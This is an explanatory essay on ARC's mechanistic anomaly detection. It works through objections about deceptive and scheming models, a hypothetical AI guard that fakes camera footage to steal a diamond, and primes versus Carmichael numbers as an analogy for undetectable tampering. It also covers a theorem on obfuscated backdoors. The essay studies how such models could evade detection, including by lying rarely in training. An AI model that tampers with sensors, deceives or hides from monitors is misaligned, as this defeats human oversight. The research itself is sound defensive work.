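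Christiano has since made ARC's programme easier to test, mainly in its earlier steps. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about becoming ARC's executive director, he calls the work a "specific and falsifiable technical bet". The bet is now that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training them. For example, researchers can give a language model random maths problems and count how many it solves, but they cannot yet predict that rate by analysing how the model works. If ARC's methods succeed, its predictions should improve faster with computing power than the best estimates from running the model. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete, and thinks that if the bet fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to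 12 months.

None of this directly tests the claim that Kumar attacked. Christiano still believes that explanations will help people define goals by the causes of what they observe, but *Returning to ARC* says in a footnote that ARC has not spent much time on this recently. He thinks the bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. If ARC cannot find them, its programme will fail without anyone learning whether tampering and real success can have the same explanation.

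### Deceptive reasoning during training

Varma's other counterexample under the Alignment Research Center's post concerns a deceptive model. If deceptive reasoning helps determine the model's outputs during training, perhaps because the model has read ARC's post and knows how the method works, then the explanation of its training behaviour would have to include that reasoning. When the model later deceives people, the mechanism it uses would already be part of the normal reason.

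Christiano says he is not sure he fully understands the example, but he thinks the method handles it. He argues, as ARC does about the model that wants paperclips, that the decision to tell the truth never changes in training, so a sub-explanation can treat it as a constant, and that sub-explanation fails to account for the first lie.

A little algebra shows when this works. The Alignment Research Center describes the general task in terms of variation. A function f gives the model's output, its value varies across the training set, and people want to know whether whatever explains that variation also explains the output on a new input. Let b be the model's belief, with b = 1 if it thinks the diamond will be safe and b = −1 if not. Let h be its decision, with h = 1 for honesty and h = −1 for lying. Its report is

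f = h × b.

If the model is honest throughout training (h = 1), a sub-explanation can fix h at 1 and still account for all the variation in the model's report, f. On a new input, the model predicts a theft (b = −1) but lies (h = −1), so it reports that the diamond will be safe (f = 1). The sub-explanation gives f = −1, the opposite report, so the rule flags the input.

Now suppose the model lies in a small share q of its training answers. To keep the calculation simple, assume that b is 1 half the time and that the lies do not depend on b. The sub-explanation replaces h by its average, 1 − 2q. The share of the variation that it fails to explain is then

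4q(1 − q).

With ε = 0.001, this sub-explanation, which treats the model's decision as a constant, is adequate only while q is at most about 0.00025, or one lie in 4,000 answers. If the model lies more often, the rule may pass later lies. In a training set of a million answers, that would take about 250 unnoticed lies. This is far fewer than the 1,000 that ε might suggest, because reversing an answer adds a lot to the variation. This version of Varma's case is a contaminated training set, and developers can fix it by raising ε if they know roughly how often the model lies.

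A cleverer model could avoid ever lying in training. Suppose its deceptive reasoning also determines how confident it sounds, so that half its reports have a strength of 1 and half 0.8, and all the reports are true. An explanation that replaces the strength with its average, 0.9, misses about 1.2 percent of the variation, which is more than ε = 0.001 allows. The deceptive reasoning therefore has to stay in the explanation, as Varma said.

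Christiano's reply can still work in this case, but only if a sub-explanation can keep the link from deceptive reasoning to confidence while leaving out the link from deceptive reasoning to lies. The rule then catches the first lie. If the explanation treats the deceptive reasoning as one piece, the rule allows whatever that reasoning produces. ARC has no finished account of how explanations divide, so this version of the objection remains open.

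A model that understands the method might also interfere with whatever carries it out. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, asks whether ARC needs a second AI to judge the first one's reasoning, and then a third to judge the second. Christiano replies that the method uses no second AI. It searches for an explanation of the training behaviour, then for a sub-explanation that covers nearly all of that behaviour but not the new input. He says both searches are problems in NP, meaning that a computer can quickly check a proposed answer even if finding one is hard.

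People can check any sub-explanation that a dishonest searcher offers, which protects the method against false alarms. The method is less protected against a searcher that withholds one. To pass an input, people have to believe that no adequate sub-explanation leaves it out, and a search that finds nothing does not prove that none exists. Christiano does not imagine using the same AI techniques for the search, and he agrees that doing so would raise further problems of deception.

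### Acting for the same reason as always

The remaining objection comes from David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who doubts that the method can catch schemers. He argues that a schemer's motive for betraying people is the same as its earlier motive for cooperating with them, which is to gain power. Christiano, by contrast, claims that the mechanism behind the variation in the model's answers changes from its beliefs in training to its strategic lies after deployment.

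In his interview with Mark Xu, Filan raises an objection similar to Matolcsi's. Somebody who learns chess has to think about new things, such as tempo and position, but at a high enough level of abstraction they reason as they did in other games. If the method ignores such differences so that an AI can deal with new problems, it may also ignore the difference between waiting for a chance to take over and taking it. Xu calls this an "extremely valid objection". He compares an AI that does something extraordinary to deflect a meteor with one that uses the meteor as a distraction while it starts a rebellion. People want to allow the first and stop the second, although both AIs are responding to a situation that is new to them.

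Xu answers that developers have to choose a particular behaviour and ask for its explanation, rather than look for anomalies in everything the AI does. Which behaviour they choose can decide whether the method catches a schemer.

In a hypothetical case, an AI guard wants power and rates each plan by how much power it will gain. On every training night, stealing the diamond scores only 2 because the owner would catch the guard and shut it down. Locking the vault scores 10, so the guard always does that. After training, it finds a way to play an old recording to the cameras. Stealing now scores 50, so the guard takes the diamond, and the owner sees a normal picture.

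| Behaviour to explain | Explanation in training | Explanation on the night of the theft | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard picks the plan with the highest score | It compares the scores and takes the highest | It compares the scores and takes the highest | Pass |
| The guard picks a plan that makes the picture look good | Locking the vault scores highest, and a locked vault keeps the diamond in view | Stealing scores highest, and the plan includes a recording | Depends on the detail |
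| Given the plan, the picture looks good | The cameras pick up light from the diamond | The cameras show a recording | Flag |

The first row is Matolcsi's argument in its purest form. The guard has the same motive and chooses in the same way on both nights, so an explanation of how it chooses covers both. But this behaviour does not involve the diamond or the cameras, and developers who wanted to detect sensor tampering would have little reason to pick it as the behaviour to explain.

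The second row is less clear. Filan suggests explaining every night by saying that the AI wanted the sensors to show a diamond and is good at getting what it wants. Xu agrees that this sounds like a valid argument, but says the explanation has to include how the action works, because wanting a result does not guarantee that a particular action will bring it about. He adds that he is not quite sure how accurate this is.

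Christiano's comments to Kumar about the human account of the predictor give Xu some support. If a heuristic argument cannot rest on a bare assertion that the predictor works, it presumably cannot rest on one that the guard is good at getting what it wants. It would have to derive the guard's success from the weights and the plan, and the derivation for a locked vault does not involve a recording. Christiano also says that the method might consider every possible explanation, and not only the parts of one. A detailed explanation that covered only the training nights would then be enough to flag the theft, even if a vague one covered both nights.

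In the third row, developers leave the guard's choice out of the explanation. They start with the plan and ask why the predictor forecasts that it will produce a good picture. Matolcsi's objection fails here because a recording is a different reason for a good picture regardless of who chose it or why, so the guard's desire for power doesn't affect the answer.

Leaving out the choice of plan also reduces false alarms. Filan imagines that the devil appears and the AI can save the diamond only by beating him at chess. If the explanation included how the AI plans, chess would look like an anomaly. Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post, raises a more realistic example. A new cancer drug can't cure patients for the normal reason, because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replies that the patient should *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason,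 but does not need to *stay* healthy for the normal reason. This distinction is hard to apply, because an explanation of the picture may include how the patient recovered.

The narrower check works only if the predictor models the plan at least as well as the guard does. If the guard models a trick that the predictor does not, the predictor may predict a good picture for the wrong reason, or for no good reason. Xu acknowledges that developers would need to know that the two have the same predictive abilities, and he has no clear answer for how they would find out.

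Developers also cannot leave the schemer out of the explanation if the schemer is the predictor itself. Xu says the simplest setting assumes a benign predictor, which he thinks is unrealistic in a variety of cases. In Christiano's example, the schemer is a video predictor that wants paperclips, so its motive is part of the computation that people have to explain.

Even there, "it wants power" explains little, because the motive is the same on every input. It cannot by itself account for why the model predicts a diamond in one case and an empty pedestal in another. Explaining that variation requires following the path from the input to the answer. In training, that path may run through the model's strategic calculations as well as its beliefs, as Matolcsi would expect. Christiano is still right that honesty and betrayal have different explanations if the model compares them in a separate part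 of its computation that always favours honesty in training.

Matolcsi's other point, about invisible sabotage during training, is harder to answer. If such sabotage occurred, the comparison would sometimes have favoured it, so treating the comparison as a constant would leave part of the training behaviour unexplained. In the simple model above, about one lie in 4,000 answers was enough to cause problems. Raising ε would help only if people knew how much sabotage there was, and by assumption they cannot see it.

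Xu recognises this problem and asks how people can know that their clean training set is clean if the AI is always trying to make it look as though there is a diamond. He suggests starting with a policy (the part of an AI that chooses actions) whose weights are still random. Such a policy cannot plan anything coherent, so if the cameras show a diamond, the diamond is there. Developers could then ask whether the diamond appears on camera for the same reason under the trained policy. But a random policy cannot foil a robbery either, so the comparison only helps detect tampering if the explanation of the picture leaves out how the diamond stayed safe.

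## Can two different mechanisms be impossible to tell apart?

Even if tampering always has its own mechanism, developers still need a discriminator to tell which mechanism produced a given forecast. The Alignment Research Center's "plan A" is the conjecture that an efficient discriminator exists for any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms. Paul Christiano, who wrote ARC's post on the question, has looked for exceptions, and his best candidate comes from an old test for whether a number is prime.

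### The Fermat test

If n is prime and a is any whole number, then aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Mathematicians write this as aⁿ ≡ a (mod n). For example, 3⁷ is 2,187, which is 3 more than a multiple of 7.

The Fermat test uses this property to look for primes:

1. Pick a random whole number a that is smaller than n.
2. Find the remainder of aⁿ on division by n.
3. Pass n if the remainder equals a.

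A computer can do the second step quickly by repeated squaring. Ten squarings turn a into a¹⁰²⁴, and the computer needs to keep only the remainder after each one. For a 300-digit number, the test takes about a thousand squarings, whereas trying every possible divisor would take far too long.

A prime always passes. Composite numbers, which are products of smaller primes, usually fail, but some pass for certain values of a. The number 15 passes with a = 4 but fails with a = 2, because dividing 2¹⁵ by 15 leaves a remainder of 8, not 2. Testing a second random value of a therefore exposes most composites that pass the first test. *Primes — Probably*, a section of an online university textbook, shows that changing a also exposes 341 and 645, but that 561 passes for every prime value of a. The number 561 also passes for every other value of a. Mathematicians call a composite number that passes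 for every a a Carmichael number, after Robert Carmichael.

### Why 561 passes

The prime factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17. As *Ghostbusting Old Factoring Ideas* (2013) points out, subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three of these divide 560. The rest of the argument takes a few steps:

- If a prime p does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. So a² leaves 1 on division by 3, a¹⁰ leaves 1 on division by 11, and a¹⁶ leaves 1 on division by 17.
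- Because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by each of the three primes. Multiplying by a once more shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder.
- If one of the primes does divide a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a both leave a remainder of 0 on division by it, so they match again.
- The difference a⁵⁶¹ − a is therefore a multiple of 3, of 11 and of 17. Since these are different primes, it is also a multiple of 561, and the test passes.

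Korselt's criterion generalises this argument. A composite number n is a Carmichael number exactly when it meets two conditions:

- n is square-free, meaning that no prime divides it more than once.
- For every prime p that divides n, p − 1 divides n − 1.

Christiano's post gives only the second condition, but the first is also necessary. For example, 9 meets the second condition because its only prime factor is 3, and 3 − 1 = 2 divides 8. But 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 2 on division by 9, so 9 fails the test with a = 2. Every power of a prime, including 25, 27 and 49, meets the second condition, but none is a Carmichael number. The slip does not damage Christiano's argument, but using the criterion to *explain* why numbers pass requires both conditions.

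Shallue and Webster combine the two using the Carmichael function λ(n). This is the smallest positive exponent k for which aᵏ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, for every a that shares no prime factor with n. A composite n is a Carmichael number exactly when λ(n) divides n − 1. For 561, λ is 80, the smallest positive number divisible by 2, 10 and 16. Since 560 is 7 × 80, 561 is a Carmichael number. For 9, λ is 6, which does not divide 8, so 9 is not a Carmichael number.

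Carmichael numbers are very rare at the sizes people can study. On the data they had, Granville and Pomerance (2001) thought it unlikely that there would be more than √x of them up to x, for any x below 10¹⁰⁰. That would mean at most 10 billion up to 10²⁰, where there are more than 2 billion billion primes, so primes would outnumber Carmichael numbers by over 200 million to one. But according to *Carmichael numbers*, a set of online project notes, Alford, Granville and Pomerance proved that there are infinitely many, so nobody could deal with them by listing them all.

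### From numbers to plans

Christiano imagines people who know the Fermat test but no better one. They notice that some random numbers keep passing, and they come up with the idea of a "prime" to explain it. This resembles people who notice that a predictor often forecasts good-looking pictures and explain the pattern by supposing that the diamond is safe. The other parts correspond as follows:

| Numbers | Plans |
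|---|---|
| A number n | A plan for the vault |
| n passes the Fermat test | The predictor forecasts a steady picture of the diamond |
| n is prime | The diamond is safe |
| n is a Carmichael number | The plan tampers with the cameras |
| Repeating the test with another a | Adding another camera |
| Searching for a prime with a rare extra property | Searching for a plan that achieves a difficult goal |

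The row about cameras is not in Christiano's list, but it fits the analogy well. A second camera shows that the robot arm only appears to hold the ball, just as a second value of a shows that 15 is not prime. Extra values of a do not help with 561.

Carmichael numbers are so rare that a random search would almost never find one. But a search for numbers that pass the Fermat test and also have an extra property, which Christiano calls P, can end up with one if P is rare among primes but common among composites. Suppose somebody wants a prime between 500 and 600 that is 1 more than a multiple of 80. The only number in that range with the extra property is 561, a Carmichael number. It passes the Fermat test, so the search returns it.

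Rare exceptions can make up most of what a search finds. Suppose there is one Carmichael number for every 200 million primes, and that P holds for one prime in 10 billion but for one Carmichael number in ten. Among numbers that pass the test and have P, Carmichael numbers would then outnumber primes by five to one. A search for such numbers would therefore find mostly numbers on which the test is wrong, even though the test is as reliable as before on random numbers.

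The same could happen with plans. In its post on explaining model behaviours, the Alignment Research Center argues that if keeping people safe gets steadily harder, for example because hostile AI systems become more sophisticated, plans that only appear to keep people safe will eventually outnumber plans that work. A powerful search for plans with good-looking forecasts would then mostly find plans that tamper with the sensors.

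In principle, the detection rule could deal with this. An explanation based on primes alone accounts for almost every pass among random numbers and does not cover 561, so the correct score for 561 is 0. But working out that score requires knowing whether 561 is prime, which is easy to check for a three-digit number but impossible by trial division for one with 300 digits.

Christiano has sketched what a true counterexample would look like. Take a function f that outputs 1 on a good share of random inputs, say a tenth. The explanation is that some condition φ holds for a tenth of the inputs, and f outputs 1 whenever φ holds. No similarly simple argument avoids φ, and there is no efficient way to test whether φ holds for a given input. The Fermat test as f and "the number is prime" as φ meet every requirement except the last, because there are efficient tests for primes. Fewer than a tenth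 of large numbers pass the Fermat test, but this doesn't change the structure of the example.

### Two tests that catch 561

The Miller–Rabin test extends the Fermat test. If aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, the tester halves the exponent and checks the new remainder, which must be a square root of 1. For a prime n, the only such roots are 1 and n − 1, because x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its two parts. If n is composite, some of its factors can divide one part and the rest the other, so the number 1 can have additional square roots.

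The tester keeps halving for as long as the remainder is 1 and the exponent is even. If the first remainder other than 1 is anything but n − 1, the number is composite. These are the remainders for 561 with a = 2:

| Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2³⁵ | 263 |

From bottom to top, the remainders are 263, 166, 67 and 1, each the square of the one before it modulo 561. Since 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only such roots would be 1 and 560, so 561 is not prime. The root 67 can also be used to find factors of 561. The product 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, and the largest factors that 66 and 68 share with 561 are 33 and 17, which multiply to 561. Most other values of a would also have shown that 561 is not prime, because only 10 of the 560 possible values let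 it pass the test.

The randomised AKS test, based on the work of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, replaces a with a + X, where X is an algebraic symbol. If n is prime, it divides the coefficient of every middle term in the expansion of (a + X)ⁿ. Modulo n, this leaves only aⁿ + Xⁿ, which is the same as a + Xⁿ. For 561, some middle terms remain. For example, the coefficient of a⁵⁵⁸X³ leaves a remainder of 187 when divided by 561.

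This shows why the ordinary Fermat test misses 561. If X were a number, the surviving terms would cancel whatever its value. Keeping X as a symbol stops terms with different powers of X from cancelling. The full expansion would be too long to write out for a large n, so the test treats Xʳ as 1 for some small r, which leaves at most r terms. A composite number still fails with high probability.

Primes and Carmichael numbers are therefore not a real example of indistinguishable mechanisms. But they could easily have looked like one, because, as Christiano points out, people had the Fermat test for many years without a reliable way to strengthen it.

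### Finding a discriminator automatically

Developers would need a discriminator for their own predictor, and they could not realistically wait for mathematicians to discover one. Benton, in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, distinguishes two claims. The first is that there is an efficient discriminator, an algorithm that takes an input and identifies which mechanism the model uses on it. The second is that some efficient algorithm can take the model and produce that discriminator. The second claim implies the first, but developers could know that the first is true and still not know how to build a discriminator. The first claim holds for the Fermat test, but nobody knows a general procedure that would turn the Fermat test into Miller–Rabin or AKS.

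Christiano thinks the second claim is false if taken literally, because somebody could scramble a program until its workings were unrecognisable. He is more interested in a weaker claim, in which the procedure also gets advice that is no harder to learn than the model itself. For a scrambled program, that advice could be the key to the scrambling, since any process that found the scrambled program would also have had to find the key.

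The length of the advice affects how hard it is to find. Suppose developers find a model by trying every possible 30-bit description, which takes about a billion attempts. If 20 bits of advice are enough to turn the model into a discriminator, finding them takes only about a million more attempts. If the discriminator needs 40 bits, finding them takes about a trillion attempts, a thousand times as many as finding the model. But real training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and might work better on one task than on another of the same length, so even short advice would not guarantee that the discriminator is easy to find.

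Miller–Rabin and AKS are both somewhat more complicated than the Fermat test, so either could be much harder to learn from scratch. Christiano hopes instead for an instruction that builds on what the model already contains, such as "randomize these parts", applied to certain parts of the Fermat test.

This does work in another of Christiano's examples, which concerns determinants. A determinant is a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (p, q) and (r, s), it is ps − qr. It can be zero because of where the grid's zeros are, as with rows (5, 0) and (7, 0), where both products are zero. It can also be zero because two products happen to cancel, as with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), where the determinant is 4 − 4. Among the large, mostly zero grids that Christiano considers, about one in a hundred has a determinant of zero because of where its zeros are, and cancellation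 is extremely rare.

We can tell the two apart by replacing every non-zero entry with a random number and recalculating the determinant. The first grid still gives zero, while the second almost certainly does not. This discriminator needs hardly any extra information because it is the original calculation with different numbers. AKS is arguably a similar change to the Fermat test, since it replaces a with a + X. Christiano thinks AKS is the more likely of the two to have a short description of this kind, though making the change still requires knowing that X should be a symbol.

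Miller–Rabin also gives some reason for hope, because the evidence it uses can already be inside the Fermat calculation. One common way to compute 2⁵⁶¹ builds up the exponent one binary digit at a time: 1, 2, 4, 8, 17, 35, 70, 140, 280, 561. The remainders for exponents 35 to 280 are 263, 166, 67 and 1. When n is prime and squaring turns a remainder other than 1 into 1, that remainder is always n − 1. A program that looked for patterns in the intermediate results for random numbers that pass the Fermat test might find this one. It might then flag 561, where squaring 67 gives 1, without using any number theory.

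However, this depends on how the model does the calculation. A computer that starts from the other end of the binary number never works out 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰ or 2¹⁴⁰. The usual explanation of why primes pass also leaves out square roots of 1, so a search based on that explanation may not cover them. A search through all patterns would find many irrelevant ones and raise false alarms.

Christiano focuses on primality because it seems the most hopeless case. An automatic method would have to discover something about prime numbers that people did not learn until the 1970s, without using any facts about numbers. He says that finding such a method would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the whole conjecture.

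### Are they really two mechanisms?

Suppose a heuristic argument for why a circuit often outputs 1 seems to deal with two cases separately. Christiano asks whether there is a general way to find either a discriminator, meaning an efficient algorithm that tells the cases apart, or a better argument that covers both. Either would satisfy him, because if one argument covers both cases, they were never fundamentally different mechanisms.

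Korselt's criterion looks like a good candidate for such an argument. Every prime meets its two conditions. A prime n is square-free, and its only prime factor is n itself, so the second condition just requires n − 1 to divide n − 1. The steps that explain why 561 passes also explain why 7 passes, because they deal with one prime factor at a time and work the same way for any number of factors.

But Korselt's criterion only explains why a number passes once it meets the conditions, not how often random numbers meet them. About one in every ln N random numbers near N passes, and Christiano knows of no way to show this without first estimating how common primes are. Explaining how often numbers meet the whole criterion therefore seems to require separating primes from Carmichael numbers again. A prime meets the second condition automatically, while a Carmichael number has at least three prime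 factors and meets it only by coincidence. Only one whole number in 80 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, and the odds are much worse for larger primes.

If the explanation must account for how often the test passes, primes and Carmichael numbers seem to remain separate. A sub-explanation limited to numbers with a single prime factor accounts for almost every pass but does not cover 561. Dividing the explanation this way is also less arbitrary than dividing it by the dust on a camera lens, because the argument about frequency needs to count prime factors anyway. Still, ARC cannot rule out a cleverer argument that estimates the frequency in a single step.

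Finding such an argument would save the conjecture, since primes and Carmichael numbers would no longer be distinct mechanisms. But it would not make the method safer. Someone who wanted a prime would still have 561, and the method would accept it because 561 passes the Fermat test for the normal reason. If tampering were related to success in the same way, the result would be a shared-explanation case. Christiano allows for this, and would like to find a precise sense in which sensor tampering and success are distinct mechanisms but primes and Carmichael numbers are not.

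Even with a single explanation, the difference would still be detectable. The Miller–Rabin test would reject 561 just as reliably as before, so a method that relied on explanations would miss a distinction that a quick test can make.

### How likely is the conjecture?

In the 2022 post, Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that some formal version of the conjecture was both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. He still considered that high enough to make the question a priority.

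The main evidence for the conjecture is that Christiano has no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms without a known efficient discriminator. Besides primes and determinants, he considers a large grid in the Game of Life, with a random pattern in a square at its centre. Cells on the right-hand edge usually come alive because a glider has reached them, and very rarely for some other reason, such as the arrival of a larger moving pattern called a medium-weight spaceship. Anyone watching the grid can easily see which it was. It would also be rather odd if a structure affected a circuit's output but no one could detect it.

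He gives reasons to doubt the conjecture. It makes a striking claim about every possible circuit, which would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and he has not seen anything quite like it before. Failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for a claim that broad, especially when so few people can search for one. Nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely, so a mathematician would have to spend a long time on vague philosophy before starting the search. Defenders may also keep adjusting the definition to exclude apparent counterexamples.

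Primality tests also undermine the intuition about hidden structure, because they can reveal that a number has factors without revealing what they are. When an ordinary composite such as 341 fails the Fermat test, for example, the tester learns only that factors exist. The argument is weaker when Miller–Rabin catches a Carmichael number such as 561 by a false square root, because that also produces factors.

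Christiano's second reason is that it is difficult to find a discriminator automatically. This seems the more serious problem for developers, because it applies even if the conjecture is true. A proof that every pair of mechanisms has *some* efficient discriminator would not by itself give developers a way to check a plan.

Christiano does not seem to have published a newer estimate for the conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives "less than 50-50" odds on the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s bet that explanations are not too hard to find. That is a different question from telling which explanation applies, but the two are related. ARC expected that an argument for why discriminators can always be found would more likely than not carry over to explanations. ARC has also made little visible progress on stating the conjecture. In its more recent research overview, the writer says he cannot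 even begin to spell out how mechanistic anomaly detection would work and doubts that any of his colleagues can, though many of them remain optimistic.

### Is this only a gap in the AI's abilities?

One commenter on Christiano's post objects that the Fermat test illustrates a lack of capability, not a problem with alignment. If sensors were vulnerable to some "etheric interference" that nobody knew about and that never left a trace in the data, an AI could not learn about it, however well aligned it was. Similarly, an AI that never sees a Carmichael number in training has no opportunity to learn that these numbers differ from primes. The commenter's solution would be to catch the interference when it happens and train the AI on the new data. The commenter adds that an AI can hardly tamper with sensors by a method it does not know about.

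Christiano replies that the AI does not need to understand the method, because it can search. An AI that runs the Fermat test on each candidate correctly predicts that 561 will pass. It can generate numbers until one passes and output it. An AI can plan the same way, considering actions until it finds one whose results look good. Christiano is worried about tampering that the AI predicts using the same laws or reasoning it learned in training. He is not worried about etheric interference that the AI cannot predict, since the AI would have no reason to choose actions that exploit it.

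This answers the claim that an AI cannot use a method it does not know about. The proposal to catch tampering and train on it also has a weakness. The AI's forecasts already match the sensors, so comparing the two gives it nothing to learn from, and someone would have to discover the tampering another way. Even with correct labels, training would help only if the AI could learn to distinguish tampering from real success. An inseparable case would rule that out, which would also affect many other approaches to alignment.

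The commenter then objects, more convincingly, that such a predictor would have to be very strange. Christiano compares it to a physics simulation so scrambled that people can see whether its results look good but cannot follow how it gets them. The commenter thinks even this would not be strange enough, because a simulation works out a chain of causes and effects, and good enough tools for examining it should be able to find where the tampering enters the chain. To be like the Fermat test, a predictor would have to handle other kinds of tampering correctly but never compute anything that differs between one particular kind and no tampering.

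The example of 561 partly supports the commenter. The telltale 67 appears among the intermediate results only if the computer carries out the calculation in certain ways, but a predictor that follows objects through a robbery would need to represent much more than a string of remainders. Christiano agrees that the model sounds bizarre, and he describes primes and Carmichael numbers as extremely unlike sensor tampering. He would still rather show that such a predictor is impossible than assume it. The commenter suggests it may be possible to prove that any sufficiently capable model of the world has distinguishable internal states for tampering and no tampering. Such a proof would have to be consistent with results from cryptography about programs whose workings nobody can recover from their code.

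## What do theorems about hidden mechanisms settle?

Cryptographers can hide one mechanism inside another so well that nobody with realistic computing power can find it, even with access to the whole program. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) proves how this affects the detection of backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that alters its output on a special input, called the trigger, and on almost nothing else.

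Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had already shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor so that no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from an ordinary one. Christiano and colleagues give the defender an easier job, which is to decide whether a given input is a trigger. Mechanistic anomaly detection also judges one input at a time.

### The game

The game uses a class of functions that turn a string of n bits into a 0 or a 1. It has five steps:

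1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It is valid if it disagrees with f at x\* but disagrees with f on a random input with probability at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with the trigger x\*.
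5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender sees the function's complete description, the input and the output, and can draw more random inputs and see the function's outputs on them. The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f\*, and also wins if the attacker's f\* was not valid. Guessing wins half the time. A class is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if a single strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

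The attacker must choose f before x\* is drawn. Suppose the class contains every function that outputs 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker could see x\* first, they could choose an f that outputs 1 only at x\* and an f\* that outputs 1 only at some other random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would then see a function that outputs 1 at one random input, and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0. The defender could not tell the two cases apart, because the attacker would have removed a backdoor rather than planted one.

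### Unlimited computing power

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number d of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The VC dimension also determines how many examples are needed to learn a function from the class. Christiano and colleagues show that the best strategy wins with a probability between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or 1/2 if that is higher.

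For example, when d = 1,000 and f\* can differ from f on only one input in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5 percent of the time. If f\* can differ on one input in a thousand, the attacker can limit the defender's win rate to about 50.05 percent, hardly better than guessing.

The defender wins by relearning the function from scratch. They draw a limited number of examples, about 200,000 when ε is one in a million, and use them to predict the output on the input they received. With so few examples, the chance that any of them falls on an input where f and f\* disagree is at most one in five, so the defender is usually learning from examples of f even if they were given f\*. They repeat this with new examples, take a majority vote, and reject if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output.

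The attacker's best reply uses the d inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible. The attacker chooses f at random from the functions that produce those patterns, then flips its output only at the trigger. The outputs on the other inputs don't reveal what the output at the trigger should have been, so the defender cannot tell that anything has changed.

### Efficient defence and obfuscation

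The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on large inputs. An efficient strategy has to finish in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Efficient learning is enough for this. In a class that is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, a fast algorithm can almost always turn random examples into a rule that is wrong on only a small share of inputs. If ε is small enough, the defender uses that algorithm for the predictions and votes as before.

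The reverse does not hold, because the defender can win even when no fast algorithm can learn the functions from examples. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class of 2ⁿ functions whose outputs are all random. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f\* to choose and the defender wins by always accepting. Christiano and colleagues let every program in the proof consult a shared random table far too big to store, and they only conjecture that ordinary fast programs can also provide an example without it.

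For general circuits, which are programs built from logic gates, however, the attacker can use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits of equal size compute the same function, no efficient procedure can tell their scrambled versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai have shown how to build such a scrambler, relying on well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

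The attacker also needs a pseudorandom function. This has a short secret key K, and without the key its outputs look like coin tosses. In the version that the attacker uses, somebody who has K can make a "punctured" key that works on every input except one and gives no usable information about the output there. The attack then goes as follows:

- The original f is a scrambled circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with the key K.
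- The backdoored f\* is a scrambled circuit that uses the punctured key on every input except x\*. At x\*, it returns a stored bit, which is the opposite of the correct one.

The proof uses a third circuit, g, built like f\* but with the correct bit stored. Since f and g compute the same function, the scrambling hides the difference between them. The circuits g and f\* differ only in the stored bit, and nobody who has only the punctured key can tell the correct bit from the wrong one. An efficient defender therefore can do only negligibly better than a coin toss at telling f from f\*.

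The backdoor changes the output on only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, which for 100-bit inputs is fewer than one in 10³⁰. With unlimited computing power, the defender would still almost always win, because the VC dimension of circuits of this size is tiny compared with 2ⁿ. The circuit contains all the evidence the defender needs, but nobody can extract it in a reasonable time.

Given the cryptographic assumptions, the theorem rules out an efficient general procedure for finding a discriminator from the circuit alone. It does not refute ARC's conjecture that every pair of distinct mechanisms has an efficient discriminator. The circuit f\* has two mechanisms, the punctured key and the stored bit, and anyone who knows x\* can easily tell them apart by checking whether the input is x\*.

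Christiano's weaker claim, which allows the procedure some advice, survives this attack because K can be that advice. A defender with K can compute the correct output for an input and compare it with the circuit's output. They don't need to trust whoever supplied K, because a wrong key would almost certainly give outputs that differ from the circuit's on at least one of a few hundred random inputs.

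### Why small decision trees are easier

A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and goes left or right depending on the bit's value, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. Christiano and colleagues found a very quick defence for trees whose number of leaves is polynomial in n, as long as all inputs are equally likely. The defender follows the given input to its leaf, counts the different bits checked on the way, and rejects if there were too many.

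A leaf reached after k such questions receives one in 2ᵏ random inputs. A tree with 1,000 leaves can have many deep ones, but together they receive few inputs. At least 99 percent of random inputs reach a leaf within 16 questions, so the defender rejects any input that needs 17 or more and seldom rejects an honest case.

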